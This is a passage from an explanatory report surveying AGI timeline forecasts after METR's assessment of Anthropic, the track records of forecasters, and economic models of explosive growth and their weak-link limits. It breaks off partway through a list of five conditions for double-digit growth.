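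Because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, the group added two other methods in August. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

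Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20 for an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Other starting values give quite different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
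| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic staff's average estimate in April) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (top of the range from METR's second trial) | 5 months | May 2029 |

Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave much the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a note that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

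### One report, one company

The biggest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. All the forecasters in the group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland had not expected even the easier Automated Coder until 2030.

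Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the single biggest influence on the change. Their simplest use of it was to extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line, which gives July or September 2027. This estimate depends on METR being right about the faster pace of progress, but not on AI having caused it. Extrapolating Anthropic's chart of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating from workers' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028.

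The group also reran its analysis using only the simulations from its full model that matched METR's estimate, a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI by November 2026. In those, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. But in August, even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. An outcome that unlikely usually suggests that something in the model is wrong, which makes it risky to rely on the few simulations that fit. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the simulations to also match a smaller speed-up in May moved the date later.

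The group had moved its dates in the opposite direction before because of the same quantity. In December 2025, its new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group reversed that judgement because of METR's estimate. So these forecasts depend heavily on a number that is very hard to measure, and the best estimate of it comes from one company, which redacted most of the evidence.

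Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives several reasons to resist the update. One is that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation for the faster progress, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, then according to one model, progress would have been 1.24 times as fast from this alone. That would still leave a factor of about 1.6 unexplained, so the objection is weak by itself.

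Tadepalli's doubts about the size of the uplift matter more. For AI labour to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, each Anthropic researcher would have to work seven times as fast. On Tadepalli's assumptions, the company would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to have the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. That implies they work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect of AI to be somewhat higher, since GPT-5.2 was already useful.

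Even a correct measurement of AI research would provide little evidence about the step from there to all white-collar work. People who expect AGI to take longer often think that AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect, and METR did not study this. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. The 35 to 65% forecast depends on most of that second step happening within months.

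Others have moved in the same direction without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had taken slow adoption as a sign that the models lacked something, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

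### What other forecasters expect

The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues. In December 2025, AI Futures Project cited a combined forecast from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave even odds of AGI by 2030. These figures are older than METR's report. The target is also easier to meet than most definitions of AGI, because a platform needs a test that somebody can check, which leaves some things out.

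The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys the same groups of people about AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that opened in April 2026. Respondents predicted when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting world events, and 2037 for the public.

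That milestone may already have passed. GPT-6 Astra completes week-long tasks half the time, so its 80% horizon should be about eight hours. The panel was also too cautious about the near term. All three groups expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours, but models had reached three hours by April.

*Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, originally presented the panel's best-known result, 23%, as the probability that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match when 2030 came. Someone could estimate 23% and still think rapid progress very unlikely or fairly likely. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

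Many researchers still expect AGI to take decades. Sarma and colleagues distinguish people who think more computing power and modest improvements will be enough from people who think AI needs new ideas. Estimates in the second group range from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, sensory contact with it, and the ability to plan. Still, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more doubtful about deep learning as a whole.

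### Who has been right so far?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public did worst, because they expected much slower progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

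| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers | AI solves a famous open mathematics problem in about 2054 | September 2026 |
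| *AI 2027* | $38 billion annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

The mathematics forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd did little better, giving the same milestone a 7% chance of being reached by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

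Todd grades his own forecasts, and the choice of forecasts matters, since 2025 looks less one-sided in other records. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) list the SWE-bench forecast among several that were too fast. They divided actual progress by the progress *AI 2027* had predicted and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. With more data, their preliminary figure on the main measure had also risen to about 75% by July 2026, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90%.

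OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation was behind. The speed-up of AI research was well behind, partly because the scenario's authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up. Nine months later, they put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Some of that change was real progress, but it also shows how uncertain the estimates are.

Progress at 75% of the pace predicted in AI 2027 is a better result for the forecast than it sounds, because the scenario was presented as a fast one. At publication, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested treating it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was about an 80% chance that actual progress would be slower.

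### Does a good record on benchmarks carry over to AGI?

Nobody has a record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet. The nearest substitute is a record of predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The later group did a little better, but the difference was too small to draw conclusions from. Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, can largely agree with Eli Lifland about next year's scores and still disagree about what happens when AI passes the tests.

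The record is also biased, because forecasts can be scored only on outcomes that someone can check, and AI improves fastest at work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons on the software tasks that are easiest and cheapest to verify are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. Forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics and programming may therefore not have underestimated AI's progress at managing a project or judging an unfinished argument. Revenue is a useful check because customers pay for results rather than test scores. Forecasters underestimated revenue too, but it can grow quickly while AI does only a small part of most jobs.

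The forecasters have also changed what they are predicting. *AI 2027* predicted when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. The group later replaced that milestone with the slightly easier Automated Coder, and its November forecast focuses on the harder Superhuman AI Researcher. Since August, its forecasts have also assumed that development proceeds as fast as technically feasible. Each change has a sensible reason, but a reader who compares only the dates will misjudge how much the forecasters have changed their minds.

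Company leaders have an incentive to predict AGI soon because doing so helps them raise money and recruit. Some people cite the companies' spending as proof that the leaders believe their predictions. Sarma and colleagues reply that the spending isn't independent confirmation, because the companies spending most are often the ones making the boldest predictions. They add that a company might spend heavily just to avoid falling behind a rival. Forecasters outside the companies have commitments too. Lifland and colleagues use their November forecast to call for a pause in frontier AI development, or at least a substantial slowdown.

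Todd's comparison suggests discounting the leaders' dates but not ignoring them. In January 2026, Dario Amodei predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Todd's rule worked for short-term predictions. If it also works for this one, the range would widen to one to six years, or early 2027 to early 2032.

Anthropic made a more specific prediction in March 2025, when it told the US government to expect "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true and tries to define it precisely enough to test. The predicted period has now begun, and whether the prediction is judged correct will depend partly on whether people accept the same definition.

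## Why do some economic models predict explosive growth?

Even if we knew when AGI would arrive, we would not know how fast the economy would grow afterwards. Economists who study that question usually take a model of ordinary growth and change one assumption, so that machines can do the work people do now. In many of these models, growth then rises to tens of percent a year, and in some the growth rate keeps rising indefinitely. The mechanism is simple, and most of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into it.

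### Why more machines aren't enough

A production function is a formula for how much an economy makes from what it has. A common one has the same form as the model of the old English economy, with capital in place of land:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*),

where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, and *Y*, *A* and *L* are again output, productivity and labour. The exponent *a* is about 0.4, because roughly 40% of American income goes to the owners of capital. If an economy doubles both its machines and its workers, output doubles. If it doubles only the machines, output rises by 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), because there is nobody extra to run them.

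*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts the US capital stock at 3.5 years' worth of output and assumes that it loses 5% of its value each year. Suppose the country also invests 25% of its output, a round figure chosen for illustration. New investment is then 7.1% of the capital stock (0.25 ÷ 3.5), so after wear and tear the stock grows by 2.1% a year. But with the same workers and technology, each addition to capital adds less output than the one before, while the cost of replacing worn-out equipment rises in step with the stock. Once the stock is 81% larger, replacement uses up all the investment, and growth stops with output 27% higher than at the start.

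Real economies avoid this because technology makes workers more productive, by about 2% a year in rich countries. They can't avoid it by investing in more workers, since higher output no longer leads to more people.

### If machines can do the work

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the extreme case, in which machines can do anything a worker can:

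*Y* = *m* × *K* + *n* × *L*.

Here *n* is what a worker produces in a year, and *m* is what a unit of capital produces in a year without human help. Trammell and Korinek describe *m* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The millionth machine now adds as much as the first. As machines accumulate, the workers' part of the total becomes negligible, and

growth = (share of output invested × *m*) − depreciation.

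| Output per unit of capital (*m*) | Growth if 25% of output is invested | Growth if 50% is invested |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 32.5% | 70% |

*Depreciation is 5% a year throughout.*

If machines replaced every worker but *m* were only 0.33, the economy would grow at 3.3% a year, the same rate as the world economy today. Replacing labour is therefore not enough for explosive growth; the machines must also produce a lot for what they cost. If 25% of output is invested, 30% annual growth requires an *m* of 1.4, which means a machine must earn back its price in less than nine months. American capital takes three and a half years to produce its own value, even with the help of the whole workforce.

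Capital can eventually drive growth by itself if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, even if machines are not perfect replacements for workers. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that the elasticity is 1 or lower today, which means that whichever of the two is scarcer holds back output.

Explosive growth might not require machines to replace people everywhere. Suppose machines take over only the making of other machines, while people are still needed to produce what consumers buy. If capital then grew by 30% a year and consumption depended on it with an exponent of 0.4, consumption would grow by 12% a year. Trammell and Korinek treat this as a special case and set it aside. If people and machines were even slightly worse substitutes in consumer industries than this example assumes, consumption could grow only as fast as workers became more productive.

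Land and minerals would remain in fixed supply, but they account for less than 5% of income. In the standard model, the long-run growth rate is productivity growth divided by the income share of the fixed inputs. If productivity rises by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year when labour is the fixed input and earns two thirds of income, and by 20% a year when land and minerals are the only fixed inputs and earn 5%.

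That calculation gives the long-run growth rate, which the economy could take a very long time to reach. If the automated economy started with today's output per unit of capital, invested 25% of its output and kept productivity growth at 1%, growth would take about a century to reach 10%. A transformation within a decade requires much cheaper machines from the start or much faster productivity growth.

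### What would an AI worker cost?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost directly. Their model economy can spend its investment on ordinary capital or on AI workers, and its technology never improves. It grows by more than 30% a year if the equipment for one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output invested. To estimate the actual cost, they assume that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain. Their figure for the brain is 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. A dollar's worth of AI hardware performed about 2 × 10^18 operations a year when they wrote, so one AI worker needs about $15,000 of equipment. An economy that invested 20% of its output would then pass the threshold.

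The calculation leaves little margin, because an economy that invests 25% of its output can afford a price of at most about $21,000. If an AI worker needed twice as much computation as assumed, the economy would have to invest 32% of its output, and if it needed ten times as much, all of it. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by far more than a factor of ten. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes that equipment loses value much more slowly than 30% a year, which is optimistic for AI chips.

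Some of the model's errors make it underestimate growth. It holds chip prices constant, although they have been falling, and it assumes AI workers are only as productive as the average American worker. A delay of a few years between investing in equipment and having it reduces the growth rate only slightly.

Robin Hanson published an early model that predicts explosive growth in 2001. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, output in his model grows by 4.3% a year until machine intelligence is widely used, then at about the rate at which computers improve, which Hanson put at 40%. His result, like theirs, depends mostly on how cheap computation becomes.

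### What better ideas add

In the models so far, the AI workers only make things. They could also do research, which would raise productivity and therefore output, and the extra output would pay for more AI workers. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy calls this the ideas feedback loop. Before people began having fewer children, population growth drove the same loop, with additional people rather than AI systems producing the ideas.

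Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on two numbers. The first is *a*, the exponent on capital, which now includes AI. The second, *q*, is the number of times productivity eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If an economy spends fixed shares of its output on capital and on research, then doubling output eventually doubles both. The extra research multiplies productivity by 2^*q* and the extra capital multiplies output by 2^*a*, so together they multiply output by 2^(*a*+*q*). Growth keeps accelerating if

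*a* + *q* > 1,

because each doubling of the inputs then more than doubles the output that pays for them.

Erdil and Besiroglu take a *q* of 0.32 for the whole US economy from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With *a* at 0.4, the sum is 0.72, so doubling capital and research raises output by only 65%, and each round of the loop adds less growth than the last. If AI replaced all labour and only land, with its 5% share, stayed fixed, the sum would be 1.27 and the same doubling would multiply output by 2.4. The sum reaches 1 when *a* is 0.68, so growth could accelerate while about a third of income still went to people and land.

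AI that automated research but not production would raise long-run growth much less. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth in technology would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grew by 1% a year. Growth could be far faster during the transition. If AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months. A burst of research on this scale might also produce the machines that automate everything else.

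Automated research could also have better returns than human research. A laboratory can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a country that hires more scientists has to take less able ones. The laboratory can also build a larger system instead of more systems of the same size, and large systems share information much faster than people do. In semiconductors, *q* may have been as high as 5, although that figure doesn't account for any help chip designers got from other industries. In AI software alone, *q* may also be above 1, so feedback there could keep accelerating progress even if the wider loop didn't.

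Trammell and Korinek take just as seriously the possibility that automating research would not cause explosive growth. If experiments have to happen one after another, adding researchers can speed up research only so much. Research may also need information that comes only from people using products, which would grow no faster than the economy. Innovation also has to be profitable. A company invests in a better product because it expects to sell it for some years before a rival improves on it, and if rivals caught up within weeks, the investment might not be worthwhile. In some models, this need for profit sets the pace of innovation, so automating research leaves growth roughly unchanged.

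### A burst instead of a new growth rate

Erdil and Besiroglu name three drivers of explosive growth: the ideas loop, the rapid build-up of AI workers, and a large one-off gain that arrives quickly. For example, an economy that tripled in four years would grow by 32% a year over that period, even if growth then returned to 2%. The third driver needs only a big enough gain and fast enough automation, without any feedback.

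They give roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100. If widespread automation is 80% likely, that implies about a 62% chance of explosive growth once automation is widespread. They add that the estimate applies economic models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

Davidson was more cautious. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, assuming sufficiently advanced AI exists. His report for Open Philanthropy also treats past increases in growth as a reason not to rule out another, though they don't help much in estimating how likely one is.

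### Korinek and Suh: 18% a year

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs to do each one. Computers improve steadily, so the line between what machines can do and what only people can do keeps moving up the ranking. The tasks don't substitute well for one another (the elasticity is 0.5). Four scenarios differ in how many hard tasks there are:

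- In business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining human-only tasks each year, without ever finishing. Output grows by about 2% a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years, and growth settles at 18% a year.
- In the aggressive scenario this takes five years. Growth settles at the same 18%, but sooner.
- In the last scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks and then meet a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse, then start growing again after about nine years, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce.

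How much automation raises output depends on how much capital is available to do the work. In one example, fully automating an economy with equal amounts of capital and labour only doubles output, but with ten times as much capital, output rises elevenfold.

The 18% comes from the formula (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18. Here 0.5 is what a unit of capital produces in a year, 0.1 is depreciation, 0.04 measures people's preference for spending now over spending later, and 2 measures their reluctance to let their standard of living change quickly.

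To sustain that rate, the economy has to invest 56% of its output. If it invested 25%, growth would be 2.5% a year (0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1), even with every task automated. Automation barely raises output per unit of capital in this model, from about 0.46 at the starting values to 0.5. Almost all of the acceleration comes from people saving more than half their income, which they choose to do because capital no longer has diminishing returns.

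Trammell and Korinek note that higher returns could make people save either more or less. Income would also shift from wages to capital, which could raise saving, because people who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages. But in some models, retired people own most of the capital and spend it.

### GATE: a quarter of world output spent on AI

*GATE* (2025) presents an Epoch AI model that also calculates how quickly AI would improve. The model has three linked parts. The first converts spending on chips, factories and research into "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The second converts effective compute into the share of work tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third calculates the economy's output, some of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest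 each year to maximize the total value of present and future consumption.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in its model can accelerate well before AI can do every task. It can pass 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when AI can do 50% to 70%. This surprised Potlogea and Ho. Tasks in the model are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so they expected the tasks left to people to hold output back more.

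The model's standard settings gave growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. The team therefore added three optional assumptions that slow growth. The first is that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less. The second is that investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never get beyond 30% of tasks. The third is that workers who lose their jobs to AI never find other work. With all three in place, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive at around full automation.

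This prediction also depends mostly on investment. The planner would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments at the time, was for $500 billion. The planner would spend so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, which makes it worth paying a great deal to automate their jobs a few years sooner. The first two brakes lower the spending only to 15% of world output.

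Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap and take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap is at least as good a reason to distrust the model's dates. They accept that investors may see obstacles that the model lacks. Two obvious candidates are the difficulty of building robots, which the model doesn't treat separately because it doesn't distinguish office work from manual work, and delays in the spread of AI through the economy, which it assumes won't happen. The model also leaves out productivity growth from anything other than AI and can't represent a software intelligence explosion, so some AI researchers find it too conservative. The finding that growth can take off before full automation held under all three brakes and deserves more weight than the date of 2027.

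### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues wrote their 2026 scenarios for Anthropic's research institute. Their model covers the United States up to 2030. It takes the spread of AI as given and calculates the effects on output, wages and jobs.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people actually use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
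| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double digits. The model multiplies the first two rows to get the third, which drives the results. In mid-2026, by the same measure, AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of that work, so it did 1.4% of all work. To reach the extreme scenario's 30% by the start of 2030, that share must grow 21-fold in three and a half years. The substantial scenario requires a ninefold rise and the modest one a threefold rise.

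The supply of capital matters almost as much. In the extreme scenario, the country has 56% more capital in 2030 than it would have had without AI. The gain in GDP would be 21% instead of 32% if investors responded more slowly to higher returns, and 43% if the supply of capital were unlimited.

The extreme scenario is a burst: growth reaches 15.4% because AI is taking over work very quickly, and it would fall once AI ran out of new work to take over. The model has no robots, and cognitive occupations make up about 62% of employment, so AI's 30% share could only about double. The ideas loop contributes almost nothing. By 2030 the extra research has raised the stock of ideas by 0.6%, partly because research still depends on physical tasks, and the model allows no feedback from research to automation. Korinek and colleagues call this effect of research on ideas a likely lower bound.

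The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so Charles Jones, a co-author, can publish one with 15% growth in 2030 while expecting AI's effects on growth to be modest for a decade or two.

### What the theory leaves open

All these models assume, rather than show, that AI can replace labour at a certain cost and speed, and work out what would follow. Small changes to the assumptions can also reverse the result. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals that accounts for 10% of income, and allow no other technical progress, growth eventually stops. When they automate research as well, output becomes infinite at a finite date. According to Davidson, the theory that predicts explosive growth with AI predicts a slowdown without it, as population growth falls.

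The models also share many authors. Anton Korinek co-wrote the review, the 18% scenarios and Anthropic's scenarios, and Erdil and Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which built GATE. Fast growth in several of these models is therefore not much stronger evidence than fast growth in one.

The theory does move the argument onto questions that people can investigate. Growth of 30% follows from ordinary assumptions once machines can do most work cheaply, so a sceptic can't just call it absurd and has to reject one of the inputs, for instance by arguing that some essential tasks will be hard to automate, that the machines will cost too much, or that people won't invest enough. Potlogea and Ho conclude that anyone who is nearly certain either way is probably overconfident.

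Theory is least helpful for predicting timing. Trammell and Korinek point out that if a machine able to do all human work can be built at any price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Suppose such a machine costs ten times as much as the workers it would replace, and wages rise by 2% a year. Employers will start buying it in about 116 years if its price stays the same, but in about six years if its price falls by 30% a year.

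## What could keep growth slow even with AGI?

Charles Jones thinks AI could speed up growth a great deal, and his models allow for an explosion, but he expects it to take decades because some tasks that everything else depends on will resist automation for a long time. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these tasks weak links. For example, a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

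### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described a closely related effect. When productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, the first industry's products become cheap and people spend a growing share of their income on the second's. Televisions have become cheap this way, while child care takes up more of a family's budget.

When automated products become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on them, overall growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It happens because an economy grows at roughly the average rate of its industries, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose the automated industries grow by 30% a year and the rest don't grow at all. While people spend half their money on automated products, the economy grows by 15% a year. Once those products make up only a tenth of spending, it grows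 by 3%, even though the automated industries still grow by 30%.

A task can hold growth back in this way even if machines can do it easily. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of baristas. Machines can already pour coffee, yet a barista in Washington earns $17.47 an hour plus tips, compared with an average wage of $2 to $3 in India. The barista earns more because customers with high incomes are willing to pay for a person, and because other employers would hire the barista away if the wage were lower.

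Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They found conditions under which growth stays steady even when machines do almost everything, and conditions under which automating research doesn't make growth explode. Matt Clancy explains the research version in his Asterisk debate with Tamay Besiroglu. Suppose every invention requires many tasks, all of them essential, and each task takes 1% more hours every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year and people move to the rest, the added labor on those tasks exactly offsets the added difficulty. Automation continues while growth stays at 2%, much as it did in the twentieth century. Growth takes off only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100%.

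### An economy of equal tasks

The last few tasks matter as much for a whole economy as they do for AI research. Imagine an economy in which workers do many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Total output is then

*Y* = 1 ÷ (average of 1/*y* over all tasks),

where *y* is the output of a single task. At the start every *y* is 1, so *Y* is 1. Now let machines do half the tasks for nothing and in unlimited amounts. For those tasks 1/*y* is zero, so the average falls to one half and output doubles. That assumes the displaced workers do nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks, each of those has twice as many workers, the average falls to a quarter, and output quadruples.

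| Share of tasks that become free | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks | Yearly growth if they move and it all takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 15% |
| 75% | 4 | 16 | 32% |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 58% |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 151% |

Automating the first half of the tasks multiplies output by four, and automating the next 40% multiplies it by another 25. In every row, growth stops once automation stops.

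Sceptics can point out that, in this example, unlimited amounts of half of everything only double output. Optimists can reply that the same model gives 15% annual growth for ten years once people change jobs, and far more if AI can do 90% of tasks. The actual gains would be smaller because real machines are neither free nor unlimited. They would also be smaller if tasks are worse substitutes than the example assumes. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 2.7-fold when half the tasks become free and workers move to the remaining ones, and 27-fold when 90% become free.

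### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They chose this value partly because most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. They also looked at computers' share of American business income, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have kept rising.

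To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Had automation stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost, because better machines would have been confined to the tasks machines already did.

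They call the ChatGPT step a "heroic measurement", and the minimum gap depends heavily on it. If automation advanced at half the rate ChatGPT reported, the gap would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Their forecasts extend this history in two ways, and in both of them automation also speeds up research:

- If machines improve at the rate they have across American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%.
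- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In a May 2026 talk, Jones gave updated figures in which growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fast case. He concluded that growth could explode, "but slowly".

The slow case is closer to an explosion than it looks. Long-run growth in the model is

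Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth and Φ measures how strongly automation and new ideas feed each other. In the slow case Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1% a year, so growth is heading for 19% a year, though it takes far more than a century to get there. With Φ at 0.9 the long-run rate would be 9%. At 1 or above there is no long-run rate, because growth keeps accelerating, and in the fast case Φ is 2.06. So a small error in the historical estimates could turn a steady economy into an explosive one. It would matter much less for the next few decades, when weak links hold growth down in either case.

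If 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth in both cases eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. But in the slow case, nobody could tell this future from the explosive one for about 75 years.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because it puts automation much earlier than Jones does. The assumed pace of automation is the simulations' weakest point as a reply to people who expect AGI soon. Even the fast case bases its pace on one industry between 1987 and 2017, whereas AGI would by definition be able to do all cognitive work within a short time. But the fast case already has the economy growing at twice its actual rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason the two groups disagree.

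Jones and Tonetti calculate that, if automation were sudden, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1%, because software is only about 2% of the economy. They put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise GDP by about 19%. The blog Conversable Economist reports the 19% figure but describes it as the effect of automating half of all inputs, which would raise GDP by 35%.

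The 19% gain is sensitive to the elasticity, rising to 50% if the elasticity is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75. The estimate also assumes that displaced office workers stay idle. If labour were the only input to production, moving them to the remaining tasks would raise the gain from 19% to 78%, or about 6% a year for a decade. Added to ordinary growth, that would be enough for the mildest version of the claim, an industrial revolution in ten years. But accountants would have to become useful electricians and carers fairly quickly, and there would have to be enough tools and vehicles for them.

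### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that standard theory allows double-digit growth, and they show how to get it from an undergraduate textbook model. They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold:

1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
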